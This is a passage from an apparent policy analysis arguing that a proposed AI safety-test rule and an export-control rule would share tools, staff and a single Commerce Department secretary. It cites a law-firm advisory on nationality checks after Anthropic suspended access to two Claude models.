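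The two rules would also share tools and staff. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers to consider whether they needed internal checks on their users' nationality. A company that built such checks to catch hackers could also use them to enforce a competitive rule. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the natural body to run the safety test, is part of the Commerce Department, as is the bureau that issues export controls. Unless Congress moved one of them, the same secretary would be responsible for both rules.
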